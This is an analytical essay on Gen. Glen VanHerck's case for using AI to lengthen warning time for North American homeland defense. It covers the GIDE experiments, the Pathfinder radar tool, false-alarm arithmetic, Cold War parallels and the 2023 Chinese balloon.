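# Gen. Glen VanHerck on AI, warning time and human decisions in homeland defense

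## 2020 to early 2021: Why VanHerck wanted more warning time

From August 2020 to February 2024, Gen. Glen VanHerck commanded the two military headquarters that defend North America. He argued that machine learning should find threats earlier to give leaders more time and more options before they have to act, and that humans should make the decisions.

VanHerck uses the term *decision space* for the time and range of options that leaders gain. He joined the U.S. Air Force in 1987, led two bomber wings and the service's Warfare Center, and then served as director of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in July 2020, before he took command, he told senators that better detection of cruise missiles was his top priority, arguing that the country can neither defeat nor deter what it cannot detect.

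### Two commands, and the people above them

One officer commands both the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and U.S. Northern Command from Colorado Springs. Canada and the United States established NORAD in 1958, and its commander answers to both governments, according to the Government of Canada's *North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)*. By tradition the commander is an American general and the deputy is a Canadian. NORAD warns of attack through air and space, controls the airspace, and since 2006 has also warned of threats approaching by sea. Northern Command is solely American, founded in 2002 after the September 11 attacks to defend the United States in every domain. It also sends troops to help with hurricanes, wildfires and, in VanHerck's first months, the pandemic.

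Much of the work is what the military calls threat warning and attack assessment. Warning is notice that something may be coming, and assessment is a judgment about whether it is an attack on North America, what kind, and where it is heading. A blip off Alaska might be a Russian bomber on a routine patrol, or an airliner with a dead radio.

The commander passes that judgment up the chain of command. If it concerns nuclear missiles, the President confers with the Secretary of Defense and military advisers, but only the President can order the use of U.S. nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The officers advise and then carry out the order. After the other steps, the President has under ten minutes left to choose. NORAD engages airborne threats on the orders of either government, according to the Government of Canada's *NORAD*. So VanHerck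 wanted more warning time largely to give other people longer to decide.

### Why the old radars gave less notice

VanHerck gave the fullest early statement of the problem in his March 2021 written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Statement of General Glen VanHerck, United States Air Force* (VanHerck, 2021). He wrote that the United States had spent thirty years fighting rogue regimes and extremists overseas while its rivals built weapons to get around its warning systems.

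Much of the argument concerns cruise missiles, which fly low over long distances like small pilotless aircraft. Russia can launch them from its own soil, bombers, ships or submarines. It claims that its air-launched Kh-101 has a range of about 4,500 kilometers, so a bomber carrying one would not need to come near Canada.

The radars facing this threat form the North Warning System, a chain built in the 1980s across the far north of the continent. Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who designed and led VanHerck's Global Information Dominance Experiments, explained the system's weakness at *"Homeland Cruise Missile Defense" Panel 1*, a 2022 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It was designed to detect bombers coming over the Pole at 36,000 feet. A small missile near the ground is harder to detect, partly because the Earth's curvature limits even a powerful ground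 radar to seeing low flyers within about 40 kilometers. VanHerck later called the system "a picket fence" that such missiles can get through, as quoted in *Action-Reaction*, a study of NORAD by Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026). They judge that the new missiles have made the system effectively obsolete, and in March 2026 they found NORAD still largely dependent on Cold War technology.

VanHerck was also concerned about hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. He noted that in December 2019 Russia had fielded its first two intercontinental missiles carrying hypersonic gliders, and he expected them to make "actionable warning and attack assessment" harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in April 2021 he told a House committee that hypersonic missiles can strike in half the time of an intercontinental ballistic missile. But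 a glider launched on an intercontinental rocket has no such advantage over an ordinary warhead on the same route. It reduces warning time mainly because it flies lower and can change course, so ground radars detect it later and nobody can be sure of its target.

### From sensors to options

*Deter in Competition, Deescalate in Crisis, and Defeat in Conflict* (VanHerck, 2021), published that spring in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, set out a program to address the complaint. The article centers on a three-part chain.

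*All-domain awareness*, the first link, means knowing what rivals are moving or preparing, from the seabed to orbit and in computer networks. *Information dominance* is the ability to pool that data, process it with AI and machine learning, and share the result faster than a rival can. VanHerck wrote that much of the data already exists but sits in systems that do not connect. The last link is *decision superiority*, which he defined as the ability to make "faster and better decisions than our potential adversaries". He gave a second definition a page later: "At its heart, decision superiority is about giving senior leaders options."

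The order of the links also varies. In one passage, awareness and information dominance produce deterrence, which then leads to decision superiority. In another, decision superiority produces deterrence. The second order makes more sense, and his worked example follows it.

In the example, sensors pick up possibly aggressive activity by a rival power. Software combines several streams of intelligence, runs millions of calculations over hundreds of images and, within minutes, infers that the rival is preparing bombers for a deployment that will raise tensions. Human analysts, freed from sorting the data, turn to "higher order processing", which VanHerck does not explain. The system then alerts decision-makers and recommends courses of action. It might propose moving long-range strike forces into position, or sending aircraft to meet the bombers beyond the range of ground radar, before they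 are close enough to release their weapons.

From here on, people make the decisions and carry them out. A leader may choose one of those moves for commanders to carry out. Or the leader may deploy nothing against the bombers. The leader could instead send the rival a message through some action in another commander's region, or give the information to the State Department and let diplomats try. In each case the rival drops its aim or achieves less of it because the Americans acted early.

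One weakness of the example is that every version ends well. The software's inference is correct, and VanHerck does not ask what would happen if the bombers were preparing for an exercise, or if the rival had staged the preparations for the satellites to see. No person in the story checks the inference before the alert goes out. Even a leader with full authority starts from a list of options that the software drafted.

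VanHerck inherited much of this scheme from his predecessor, Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy. In *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (November 2020), O'Shaughnessy imagined software that would learn that orders for spare parts tend to precede a deployment, or that commodity prices shift near a base. He wrote that "humans will still make the decision", from a better-informed position.

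O'Shaughnessy also cited a real example from the spring of 2020, when Northern Command used a model that forecast COVID-19 outbreaks two weeks ahead. On April 14 the model flagged the area around Stamford, Connecticut, and the command sent medical teams. New cases there rose from 412 on April 19 to 2,109 by April 22. The forecast gave the commander extra time to respond, which he used. But this is one success, described by the officer who ran the effort, and the model did not have to detect an adversary hiding its preparations.

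### How the minutes add up

A simple identity makes the argument easier to check:

**time to deliberate = warning time − processing time − time to carry out the response**

As an illustration with round numbers, if a radar first detects a cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour when it is 400 kilometers from its target, defenders have 30 minutes of warning. If the radar detects it at 1,600 kilometers, they have 120 minutes. If it takes 10 minutes to identify the missile and 15 to carry out a response, leaders have 5 minutes to think in the first case and 95 in the second.

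| Distance at first detection | Warning time | Left to deliberate, 10 min processing | Left to deliberate, 5 min processing | Left to deliberate, instant processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 30 min | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| 1,600 km | 120 min | 95 min | 100 min | 105 min |

Eliminating the software's processing delay adds 10 minutes for deliberation, while detecting the missile 1,200 kilometers farther away adds 90. Processing and response take 25 minutes, so a missile first detected closer than about 333 kilometers leaves no time to deliberate. At the 40-kilometer radar horizon, the missile is three minutes away.

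Strohmeyer told the CSIS audience that 250 kilometers of continuous tracking would give defenders almost 15 minutes to decide. Over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect targets thousands of kilometers away, would give hours of warning. VanHerck told the House committee that domain awareness, including those radars, was his first budget priority. The Congressional Budget Office ranked radar range as the most significant factor in how well a cruise missile defense works, in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021).

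Faster processing still helps, especially when warning is short. At 400 kilometers, cutting processing time from 10 minutes to 5 doubles the time left to think. But some of the delay has little to do with computing. Many civilian aircraft fly over the United States, and the Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* points out that defenders must positively identify a target as a threat before they engage it. Any delay in identification further reduces the little time they have.

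Machine learning can also lengthen the warning itself, the use VanHerck cared about most. An algorithm might find a faint track in radar data that older software discards, as Pathfinder, a prototype at NORAD's air defense sectors, was meant to do. Or it might detect unusual activity at a bomber base days before anything takes off. VanHerck called this moving "left of launch", as on a timeline. He told senators in March 2021 that he wanted to get further left "of the archer, before takeoff", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD*. He wanted strategic warning, meaning notice that an adversary is preparing to attack, which gives days instead of the minutes left once weapons are in the air. Such warning is less certain than detecting a missile in flight, because fueled bombers on a runway could mean several things, and some of the time gained will go to working out which.

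VanHerck's two definitions of decision superiority differ. "Faster decisions" means that the whole sequence, including the human choice, finishes sooner than the rival's, while "more time to decide" means that the human part can last longer. The two are compatible if machines speed up the rest of the sequence enough to leave people more time. VanHerck's Senate testimony can be read that way, since he wrote that decision space "is where the true value of improved domain awareness resides". The article, however, puts the emphasis on speed when it describes getting inside a rival's OODA loop, which means completing the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting before the opponent does. A leader who takes that seriously will feel pressure to use the extra 90 minutes to act first. VanHerck's definitions don't establish whether that should take priority over using the time to deliberate.

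### Would being seen deter anyone?

VanHerck also thought that early awareness would help prevent attacks. This part of his case rests on a distinction the political scientist Glenn Snyder made in the late 1950s between deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with losses greater than its gains, and deterrence by denial, which makes the attacker doubt that the attack would succeed. Turnbull and Polley (2022) kept the same distinction in a military briefing.

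VanHerck accepted that nuclear weapons, which deter by threatening punishment, remained the foundation of American defense, but he thought they might not deter a smaller attack. A rival might fire a few conventional missiles at North America, or attack its networks, and bet that the damage would be too small to provoke a nuclear reply. The likely motive would be to keep American forces from leaving for a war elsewhere. He described a Russian doctrine of non-nuclear strikes on critical infrastructure to force an end to a conflict. He suspected that China would want to slow the movement of forces across the Pacific, and that it would probably have conventionally armed cruise missiles for this purpose within five years.

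An American president facing such a threat would have two poor choices, either to attack first and risk escalation or to take the hit and respond afterward. VanHerck was still making this point in March 2022, when *Generals Say Integrated Deterrence Is Key to Protecting U.S., Allies, Partners* (Vergun, 2022) reported his complaint that such weapons were "eroding our decision space".

Early detection is supposed to help because a limited strike depends heavily on surprise. If a rival's planners believe the Americans will know when crews walk out to their aircraft, they have to expect interceptors already in position, and perhaps a public accusation before the first bomber takes off. They can't then assure their leaders that the strike will work, though it still might.

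VanHerck uses "denial" more loosely than Snyder. In the bomber example, aircraft sent to intercept would deny success, while long-range strike forces moved into position threaten retaliation, which is punishment. He presents both as products of a strategy of denial. Northern Command's own journal, The Watch, added to the confusion in October 2021 by describing "end-game defeat", VanHerck's phrase for stopping an attack at the last moment, as deterrence by punishment, though shooting down a missile does not punish the attacker. The distinction matters for warning systems because punishment requires knowing who attacked, even if the answer comes late, while denial requires enough notice to intervene.

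It also requires that the rival know about the notice. Turnbull and Polley list communication, along with capability and credibility, as a condition of any deterrence, and VanHerck agreed. He wanted "unambiguous communication" of what the United States could counter, and suggested revealing selected secret programs. He did not discuss the risk that a rival that learns how the Americans spotted its preparations can hide them better next time, or fake them.

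An enemy must also have reason to fear the response. VanHerck wrote that information and sensors needed the backing of conventional forces able to defeat an attack below the nuclear threshold. In 2021 those forces were limited. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cheapest nationwide cruise missile defenses it examined would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years, for the contiguous states alone. An enemy could still overwhelm those defenses by firing many missiles at one place, or use a simpler weapon, such as a truck bomb.

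Tom Karako, who directs missile defense research at CSIS, objected that the budget office had assumed a perimeter around the whole country. The design he and Strohmeyer presented heavily protects a few critical areas, and their colleague Wes Rumbaugh estimated that it would cost about $1.2 billion a year to run once complete. Karako's objection is strong on cost, since a rival that wants to stop troops and aircraft from deploying has fairly few targets. He also dismissed the truck bomb as thinking from 1995.

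VanHerck told a House committee in April 2021 that he was still trying to get a policy on what the country must physically defend. He guessed that it would cover the continuity of government, nuclear forces and their command systems, the means of sending forces abroad, and the defense industry. But he wanted to avoid relying on interceptors if he could. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying, "I don't want to be shooting cruise missiles down in our homeland."

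That makes what leaders do before a launch matter most, and some of those moves are dangerous. VanHerck called long-range conventional strike escalatory, yet moving such forces into position is the first option his imagined software recommends. A rival could mistake bombers sent forward to deter for bombers preparing to attack, and might decide to act sooner. Early warning would then have left both governments with less time.

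## 2021: The experiments and the claim that humans make all the decisions

The first big test VanHerck watched as commander was the Air Force's demonstration of its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect sensors and weapons from all the services in one network. It ran from August 31 to September 3, 2020. Northern Command led the planning of the scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020). In it, Russia acted against American interests overseas, and the United States moved forces to deter it. The crisis then escalated to cyberattacks and satellite jamming, and finally to six cruise missiles fired at the American homeland. Drones stood in for the missiles, and a howitzer shot one down.

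The planners needed a missile attack to practice against, so the script is not evidence of how Russia would react. Still, they evidently found it plausible that deterrence would fail this way.

VanHerck said that people can doubt AI's ability to process this much information, but "I am not skeptical after today" (Pope, *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together*). Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisition, was less impressed by the software that proposed courses of action. He told reporters that it had "more work to do" and said, "I would not give it the check box." He added that VanHerck and the operators would happily have taken it as it was.

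VanHerck also liked that the software reported higher confidence each time it looked at the threat, according to The Watch's *Dominating the Next-Gen Battlespace* (2021). Rising confidence is useful only if the confidence figures roughly match how often the software is right, and a few staged drone flights can't establish that.

Northern Command then began its own series, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, or GIDE. The first, in December 2020, was a table-top exercise with four other commands. Staff gave an algorithm old signals intelligence and satellite images of enemy force movements, and it generated possible enemy plans and recommended responses, according to Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Developing, Testing AI Tools To Implement JADC2* (2021). (JADC2 is the Pentagon's wider plan for sharing data among all its forces.)

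GIDE 2 followed on March 22 and 23, 2021, with a live flying exercise and leaders from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations by region or by function. In NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021), VanHerck called it "monumental" to have every command working in one shared environment. He said the intent was "to place a demand signal on the department to move quicker". The experiments were therefore partly meant to persuade the Pentagon, which is a reason to read the results with some caution.

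### What happened in GIDE 3

GIDE 3 ran from July 8 to 15, 2021, again with all 11 commands. The opponent was an unnamed "peer competitor". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, VanHerck later let slip that the experiment was focused "to the west" and that Indo-Pacific Command was critical to it, which suggests the opponent was China.

The scenario centered on contested logistics, which means moving troops and supplies while an enemy tries to stop them. For example, if the Panama Canal became unavailable, commanders in different regions would have to work out together what would be delayed, which other routes they could use, and how much risk each route carried.

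The experiment had three stages, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*. The first focused on earlier warning and used alerts drawn from 120 days of real geopolitical events. In the second, the commands drew up deterrence options and replanned their logistics. The third tested Matchmaker, a tool from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, against live aircraft and other forces playing the threat. Matchmaker combines live data with analysts' assessments to draft defensive options, according to FedScoop's *DOD tests new machine learning capabilities for JADC2*. It is a decision support system, meaning software that analyzes data or proposes options for a person who keeps the authority to decide.

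### From a full parking lot to a list of options

VanHerck explained the warning software using the example of a parking lot. Suppose the lot outside a rival's naval headquarters holds about 200 cars on weekdays and 20 on Sundays (these numbers are invented). The software learns this pattern by counting the cars in many images. One Sunday it counts 180. That differs from the usual 20 by much more than the limit operators have set, so the software issues an alert.

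An operator responds to the alert by pointing another sensor at the site, perhaps a satellite with a sharper camera, which might show crews loading missiles onto ships. The alert and the new images go into a shared three-dimensional picture that every command can see. Software then checks which American ships and aircraft are ready and drafts responses, and a commander chooses one or none of them. For GIDE 2, Strohmeyer had described a tool that would recommend which fighters to launch at an approaching bomber, with the time each option would take and its chance of a successful intercept.

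VanHerck said that this gave "days" of warning. Some of that time comes from watching headquarters, where activity can begin well before anything leaves port. The rest comes from software that can examine images within minutes, when they used to wait for a human analyst, sometimes for days. The software notices sooner what a rival is already doing, but people still have to work out why. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the idea to predicting the future in *Minority Report*, which is more ambitious than what VanHerck described.

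### Pathfinder and the other 98%

Pathfinder, the radar tool, is used much closer to the time of an attack. Before it, NORAD's controllers watched separate feeds and passed information by telephone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, VanHerck told an audience in August 2021 that a controller who saw a Russian bomber would call the command center, someone there would call the right region, and his headquarters would get a call only after that. Pathfinder combines raw radar feeds with flight plans, air traffic signals and weather data, and works out which blips belong to the same object.

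VanHerck's favorite example was a gyrocopter that a man landed in Washington in 2015. No single system had tracked it fully. VanHerck said that when NORAD ran that day's data through Pathfinder, the aircraft was "easily detected" (Air Force Times, *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats*, 2021). But the testers knew there was a gyrocopter to find, and VanHerck did not say how many birds or clouds the software would have flagged that afternoon.

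The evidence on speed is thin as well. In October 2020 Pathfinder's director, Col. Ross Morrell, could offer no metrics showing that it sped up the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Mike Brown, who ran the Pentagon unit that helped build it, told reporters that operators have about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack is coming and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that". Brown called this a reduction in decision time, which sounds like the opposite of what VanHerck wanted. It helps VanHerck's case if Pathfinder shortens the processing and leaves people more time to deliberate.

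At the July 2021 briefing, VanHerck said NORAD had applied Pathfinder to the raw data from the North Warning System, the aging chain of Arctic radars, and found that "about 98 percent" of it had gone unanalyzed, Defense Daily reported. Pathfinder could now assess all of it.

Much of what a radar receives is weather and other clutter, which older software discards to keep the screen readable, so the 98% figure does not mean that NORAD had been missing that share of aircraft. The software can discard real objects too, and Pathfinder did find very small drones that officers had thought the radars could not detect. But examining all the data also creates more chances to mistake a flock of geese for a missile. No software can detect a missile below the radar's horizon, because the radar receives no echo from it.

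Aranake reported in National Defense that by April 2022 VanHerck was saying the whole military processes 2% of the data it collects. This claim is far broader than the one about the Arctic radars, though the figure is the same.

### The July 28 briefing

VanHerck presented GIDE 3 at the Pentagon on July 28, 2021. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) reported that he gave few specifics because much of the experiment is classified. But he was definite about how much time could be gained: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." He said he could use that time to position forces, send a rival a public or private message, and give options to the Secretary of Defense or the President. He thought the commands could start using the software "tomorrow", since companies such as Amazon and Google had pooled data this way for years.

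He also thought that a lack of trust could hold it back. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon, Congress and the public had to understand "that machines aren't making decisions". Earlier in the briefing he had said more strongly that "humans still make all the decisions" and that machines can provide options.

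The claim that humans make all the decisions is probably accurate as a statement about authority. Nothing public about GIDE 3 suggests that software could launch an aircraft or move a ship by itself. The response had a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve it before the system could carry it out.

At the same briefing, VanHerck complained that intelligence analysts had sometimes studied material for days before anyone else could use it. He wanted policy to let machines examine the raw data so that commanders could see the results sooner. Some of those days were surely wasted while material sat in a queue, but on others an experienced person was deciding whether it meant anything. Under VanHerck's plan, software would take over part of that judgment before commanders chose a response. Even a senator who was sure that a general makes the final decision could want to know how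 often the alerts are wrong.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

One reporter came close to raising that problem when she asked whether there was a danger of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). VanHerck took her to mean that AI might drive escalation in a loop. She agreed, but added that she was also thinking of the people, who would interpret a large amount of information through a biased view of the adversary's intentions.

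VanHerck replied that the danger was "exactly the opposite". He said the United States usually learns late what a rival is doing, so it reacts late, when leaders may be forced into an escalatory response. If leaders know earlier, he said, they can pick up the phone or position forces to deter the rival. He added that the software only makes existing information available sooner.

The argument is persuasive because a president who first hears about a bomber deployment when the bombers are in the air has no time to send an envoy. In an interview that month with Breaking Defense, VanHerck used Russia's build-up near Ukraine in March 2021 as a hypothetical case. He said three more days of notice would have given diplomats and allies time to take positions or negotiate.

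But Russia did not invade that spring. An early alert would have been right about the troops but would not have helped determine whether an attack was imminent. VanHerck put phone calls and deployments in the same sentence as if they carried the same risk. Three days of calls would have done little harm either way, but three days of American deployments might have frightened Moscow, and the Russian reaction could then have looked like proof that the alert was right.

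The software may also favor a deployment over a phone call to a foreign minister. VanHerck told the reporter that the database would hold the readiness and availability of aircraft and ships, so commanders would know at once which options they had. Such a database makes it easy to draft military moves but is less help in drafting a diplomatic conversation. The public accounts of GIDE 3 name military commands, Pentagon offices and allies as participants, but no diplomats, so there is no sign that anyone tested the phone call.

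VanHerck never answered the part about bias. A close historical parallel is Project RYAN, a huge intelligence effort that the Soviet Union began in 1981 to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. The project used computers alongside human reports, according to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*. Soviet intelligence had much the same complaint as VanHerck about warning time. In February 1983 the KGB told its officers abroad that American missiles due in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes, and that early discovery would lengthen the "period of anticipation" available to Soviet leaders.

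The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists unusually large numbers of cars at the White House and near government offices as a warning sign. Another sign was troops held at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". Anyone who accepts that second sign is hard to reassure, because an innocent explanation then counts as evidence of a planned attack. In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer matched several signs that the KGB later put on its list. The Soviet government knew that the exercise was routine, and historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

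In its cable, the KGB said Moscow wanted the extra time for retaliation. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a historical study published by the CIA, infers from the stress on very early warning that the Soviets planned to strike first if they became convinced that an attack was coming. This inference concerns secret plans, but it is reasonable, and it directly contradicts VanHerck's assumption that leaders with more time will use it to calm things down.

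The Nuclear Museum quotes a recollection of KGB officers who counted cars for RYAN and "cut facts out of whole cloth" to satisfy headquarters. Software could fix that weakness, because a camera and an algorithm would count the cars without inventing facts. But they can't determine why the cars are there, and a full parking lot looks like preparation for war mainly to someone who already expects one.

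### Five false alarms a day

Even when people are unbiased, rare events are a problem for any alarm. Suppose software checks 500 sites every day, and an ordinary site has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. Suppose also that a rival makes one real preparation for an attack every 100 days, and the software has a 90% chance of catching it. These numbers are invented because no real ones are public.

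The software would produce about 5 false alerts a day, or 500 over the 100 days. Over the same period it would produce 0.9 real alerts on average:

**share of alerts that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.18%**

So if the software catches nine preparations out of ten, roughly 1 alert in 560 is real. Even this estimate is generous, and if a real preparation came once in ten years, about 1 alert in 20,000 would be real.

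This is why the second sensor matters so much. If it clears 95% of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the real ones, 25 false alerts and 0.81 real ones remain, so about 1 in 32 is real. Operators would get a false alert roughly every four days and could examine each one properly.

The improvement depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. A sharper camera probably won't confirm a false alert caused by a cloud shadow, but it will confirm one caused by a military exercise, because the extra cars and the loaded ships are really there. Suppose 100 of the 500 false alerts come from exercises and the second sensor confirms 90 of those. It clears 95% of the other 400, leaving 20.

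| | False alerts in 100 days | Real alerts in 100 days | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 500 | 0.90 | about 1 in 560 |
| With second sensor, no exercises | 25 | 0.81 | about 1 in 32 |
| With second sensor, 100 alerts from exercises | 110 | 0.81 | about 1 in 137 |

Most of the remaining alerts now come from exercises, and they arrive with confirming images. These alerts are the most likely to persuade a commander. More images won't help much, but knowing the rival's intentions would. That knowledge might come from an intercepted order or from a phone call.

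Operators could also make the software less sensitive. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, about 1 first alert in 84 would be real, but the software would miss four preparations in ten. Whoever sets that threshold trades false alarms against missed preparations before a general sees anything, and a site that the software never flags doesn't reach the general. So humans can make every decision and still depend heavily on an earlier choice about what to show them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could increase that dependence.

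### What Northern Command did not publish

Northern Command never published real figures to replace the invented ones. It gave no false-alarm rate for GIDE 3 and no count of threats the software missed. It also reported no comparison group, such as a second team working through the same 120 days of events with the old methods. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many of the "days" came from the software and how many from putting 11 commands in one shared system for a week. Some of this information may exist in classified files.

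VanHerck's plan for the software made such figures less likely to appear. He wanted to "build the bike while we ride it", meaning the commands would use the tools while working out procedures that normally take years of testing before anything enters service. That is a sensible way to improve a map display, but it is riskier for an alarm about war, because real attacks are so rare that daily use will seldom reveal a missed one.

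The closest thing to an outside review came four years later, after the Pentagon's central AI office had taken over the series. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that the GIDE events had generally been successful "according to DOD officials". Its main example was U.S. Central Command, which said it could now identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. That figure measures volume, and the auditors did not check the accuracy of the 2021 warnings. They found that the Pentagon had not shared the lessons widely and had no framework for measuring progress on the larger data-sharing effort. In 2026 CSET, a Georgetown University research center, was still recommending that the Pentagon pay for teams to help the combatant commands evaluate such software.

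## 2022 to 2026: From the last years in command to Golden Dome

VanHerck told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written testimony in March 2022 that expert human analysts would always need to be in the loop, but he also asked for machines to speed up their work. In a passage quoted in Defense News' *NORAD's VanHerck says artificial intelligence capabilities lacking* (2022), he wrote that AI and machine learning would let users pull what they need from existing data and "expand their decision space and options".

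This goes further than his 2021 promise that humans make the decisions, because an analyst interprets data and usually doesn't make decisions. People can do three separate jobs in a system like this: interpret the data, choose a response, and release a weapon. In his 2022 remarks, VanHerck was clear that people choose the response. He was less clear about who interprets the data, and he said almost nothing about who releases the weapon.

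VanHerck returned to his parking-lot example with reporters on April 25, 2022, in a session transcribed in the Defense Writers Group's *General Glen D. VanHerck* (2022). In the example, an analyst is still in the loop, but only after the software has picked where to look. "It's not about machines making decisions," VanHerck said, which is a fair description of who chooses the response.

He again gave a phone call as one use of early notice. But he had told another reporter in the same session that the law bars him from communicating directly with the Russians, so someone else would have to make the call. His own option as an operational commander was to send troops.

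VanHerck was more cautious about cyberattacks. He wanted proper attribution before anyone called an intrusion an attack on the homeland, so that the United States would not "inadvertently escalate". He did not apply the same test to possible warning signs such as a crowded parking lot, although it would suit them too.

### The AI he lacked

VanHerck also told the reporters, "I don't have what I need", meaning AI and machine learning that would give American and Canadian leaders decision space. Nine months earlier he had said that the commands could start using the GIDE software "tomorrow". He still thought the technology existed, but he complained that the Pentagon bought software the way it bought ships, one step at a time.

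VanHerck asked for a modest amount of money. Defense News reported that Northern Command wanted an extra $29.8 million for computer equipment and for preparing its joint operations center with NORAD to run AI. The request was on the command's list of unfunded priorities, which are items a commander wants that the President's budget left out. The same list requested about $50 million to demonstrate a raised sensor that could guide an interceptor to a cruise missile, and just over $5 million to digitize some of the old Arctic radar sites. These projects would not have replaced longer-range radar, and VanHerck did not suggest they would.

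He hoped the Pentagon would take over GIDE, which had held four events by then. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, ran the series from the fifth event on. The transfer was a success for VanHerck, who had wanted the experiments to push the whole department, but it did not by itself put working software in his operations center.

### A week to decide about a balloon

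In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America and tested VanHerck's ideas against a real intrusion. The balloon was about 200 feet tall and carried equipment the size of a small airliner. The dates below come mainly from officials' testimony in the U.S. Senate's *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | The balloon | The decision |
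|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Radar detects it approaching Alaska | VanHerck judges it no military threat, keeps watching and reports it |
| January 31 | It enters the airspace of the lower 48 states | President Biden receives a first briefing and asks for options to shoot it down |
| February 1 | It is over the United States | Biden authorizes a shootdown once the risk to people below is acceptable |
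| February 3 | It continues east | Biden approves a plan to act over water |
| February 4 | An F-22 shoots it down six miles off South Carolina | Northern Command carries out the order |

*Statement From Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III* reports the February 1 authorization, and *Statement from Gen. Glen VanHerck* (2023) puts the shootdown at 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Radar may not have provided the first warning. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing an NBC report, wrote that intelligence officials had alerted VanHerck to the object and that he discussed it by phone on January 27 with Gen. Mark Milley, the country's top military officer.

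Leaders had about a week, far longer than they would have with any cruise missile. When a reporter asked whether VanHerck had run out of time to act near Alaska, he answered, "It wasn't time." He explained that the balloon had shown neither a hostile act nor hostile intent, so he could not act immediately on his own authority. The China scholar Erickson (2023) reposted the Pentagon's transcript of that briefing in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*.

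He defined those terms a few days later. Firing a missile or dropping a bomb is a hostile act, and maneuvering into an offensive position against American forces shows hostile intent. In either case he could engage without asking anyone. Otherwise the two governments had to discuss it. The judgment about how an object is behaving therefore also determines who decides how to respond. If software ever made that judgment and got it wrong, the decision could move from the President to a general, even though a human would still make it.

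Officials told the senators they had waited to shoot down the balloon so they could study it, keep debris off people, and have a better chance of recovering the wreckage from water. Lt. Gen. Douglas Sims of the Joint Staff said they had rated the risk of Chinese intelligence collection as low to moderate and the risk to people on the ground as moderate to significant. NASA's estimate that debris could spread six or seven miles helped them decide where to shoot it down. Meanwhile, VanHerck warned military sites along the route so they could hide their activities.

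This seems like a good use of decision space, though Sen. Susan Collins objected that three days passed before anyone briefed the President, and that the military could have acted over remote parts of Alaska. VanHerck said he had a good indication from the beginning that the object was a surveillance balloon, so faster data processing would not have shortened the delay, which came from officers' judgment about what was worth taking to the President.

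There was little diplomacy that week either. Jedidiah Royal, a Pentagon official, told the senators that the United States had contacted Beijing during the crossing and had tried again since. He said part of the plan was to encourage China to open its lines of communication. VanHerck's phone call would depend on those lines being open.

### What the radar filters had hidden

When VanHerck admitted to a "domain awareness gap," he was referring to four earlier balloons that NORAD had failed to detect, three during the first Trump administration and one early in Biden's term. Intelligence agencies worked out afterward, from other sources, that those balloons had come near or crossed North America.

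Radar settings were part of the explanation. VanHerck described them in a February 12 briefing, transcribed in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (Erickson, 2023). Radars filter out clutter by speed, using limits called velocity gates. A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a gate that removes birds and weather can also remove the balloon. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted some gates and began to see more small, slow objects.

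A reporter asked why NORAD had not changed the gates in August 2022, when officials briefed Congress on China's balloons. VanHerck said they had not seen a need to. Melissa Dalton, the assistant defense secretary for homeland defense, added that much of that intelligence made sense only in retrospect.

Pathfinder was supposed to be analyzing all the raw data from the Arctic radars, yet until February 2023 the filter was still removing slow objects. VanHerck did not explain why. Perhaps Pathfinder did not cover the relevant radars, or perhaps it took in the slow returns but nobody had set it to flag them. Better processing could probably have caught some of the earlier balloons as they passed, and it might distinguish a balloon from a flock of birds without flooding the screen, but people first have to decide that slow objects are worth finding.

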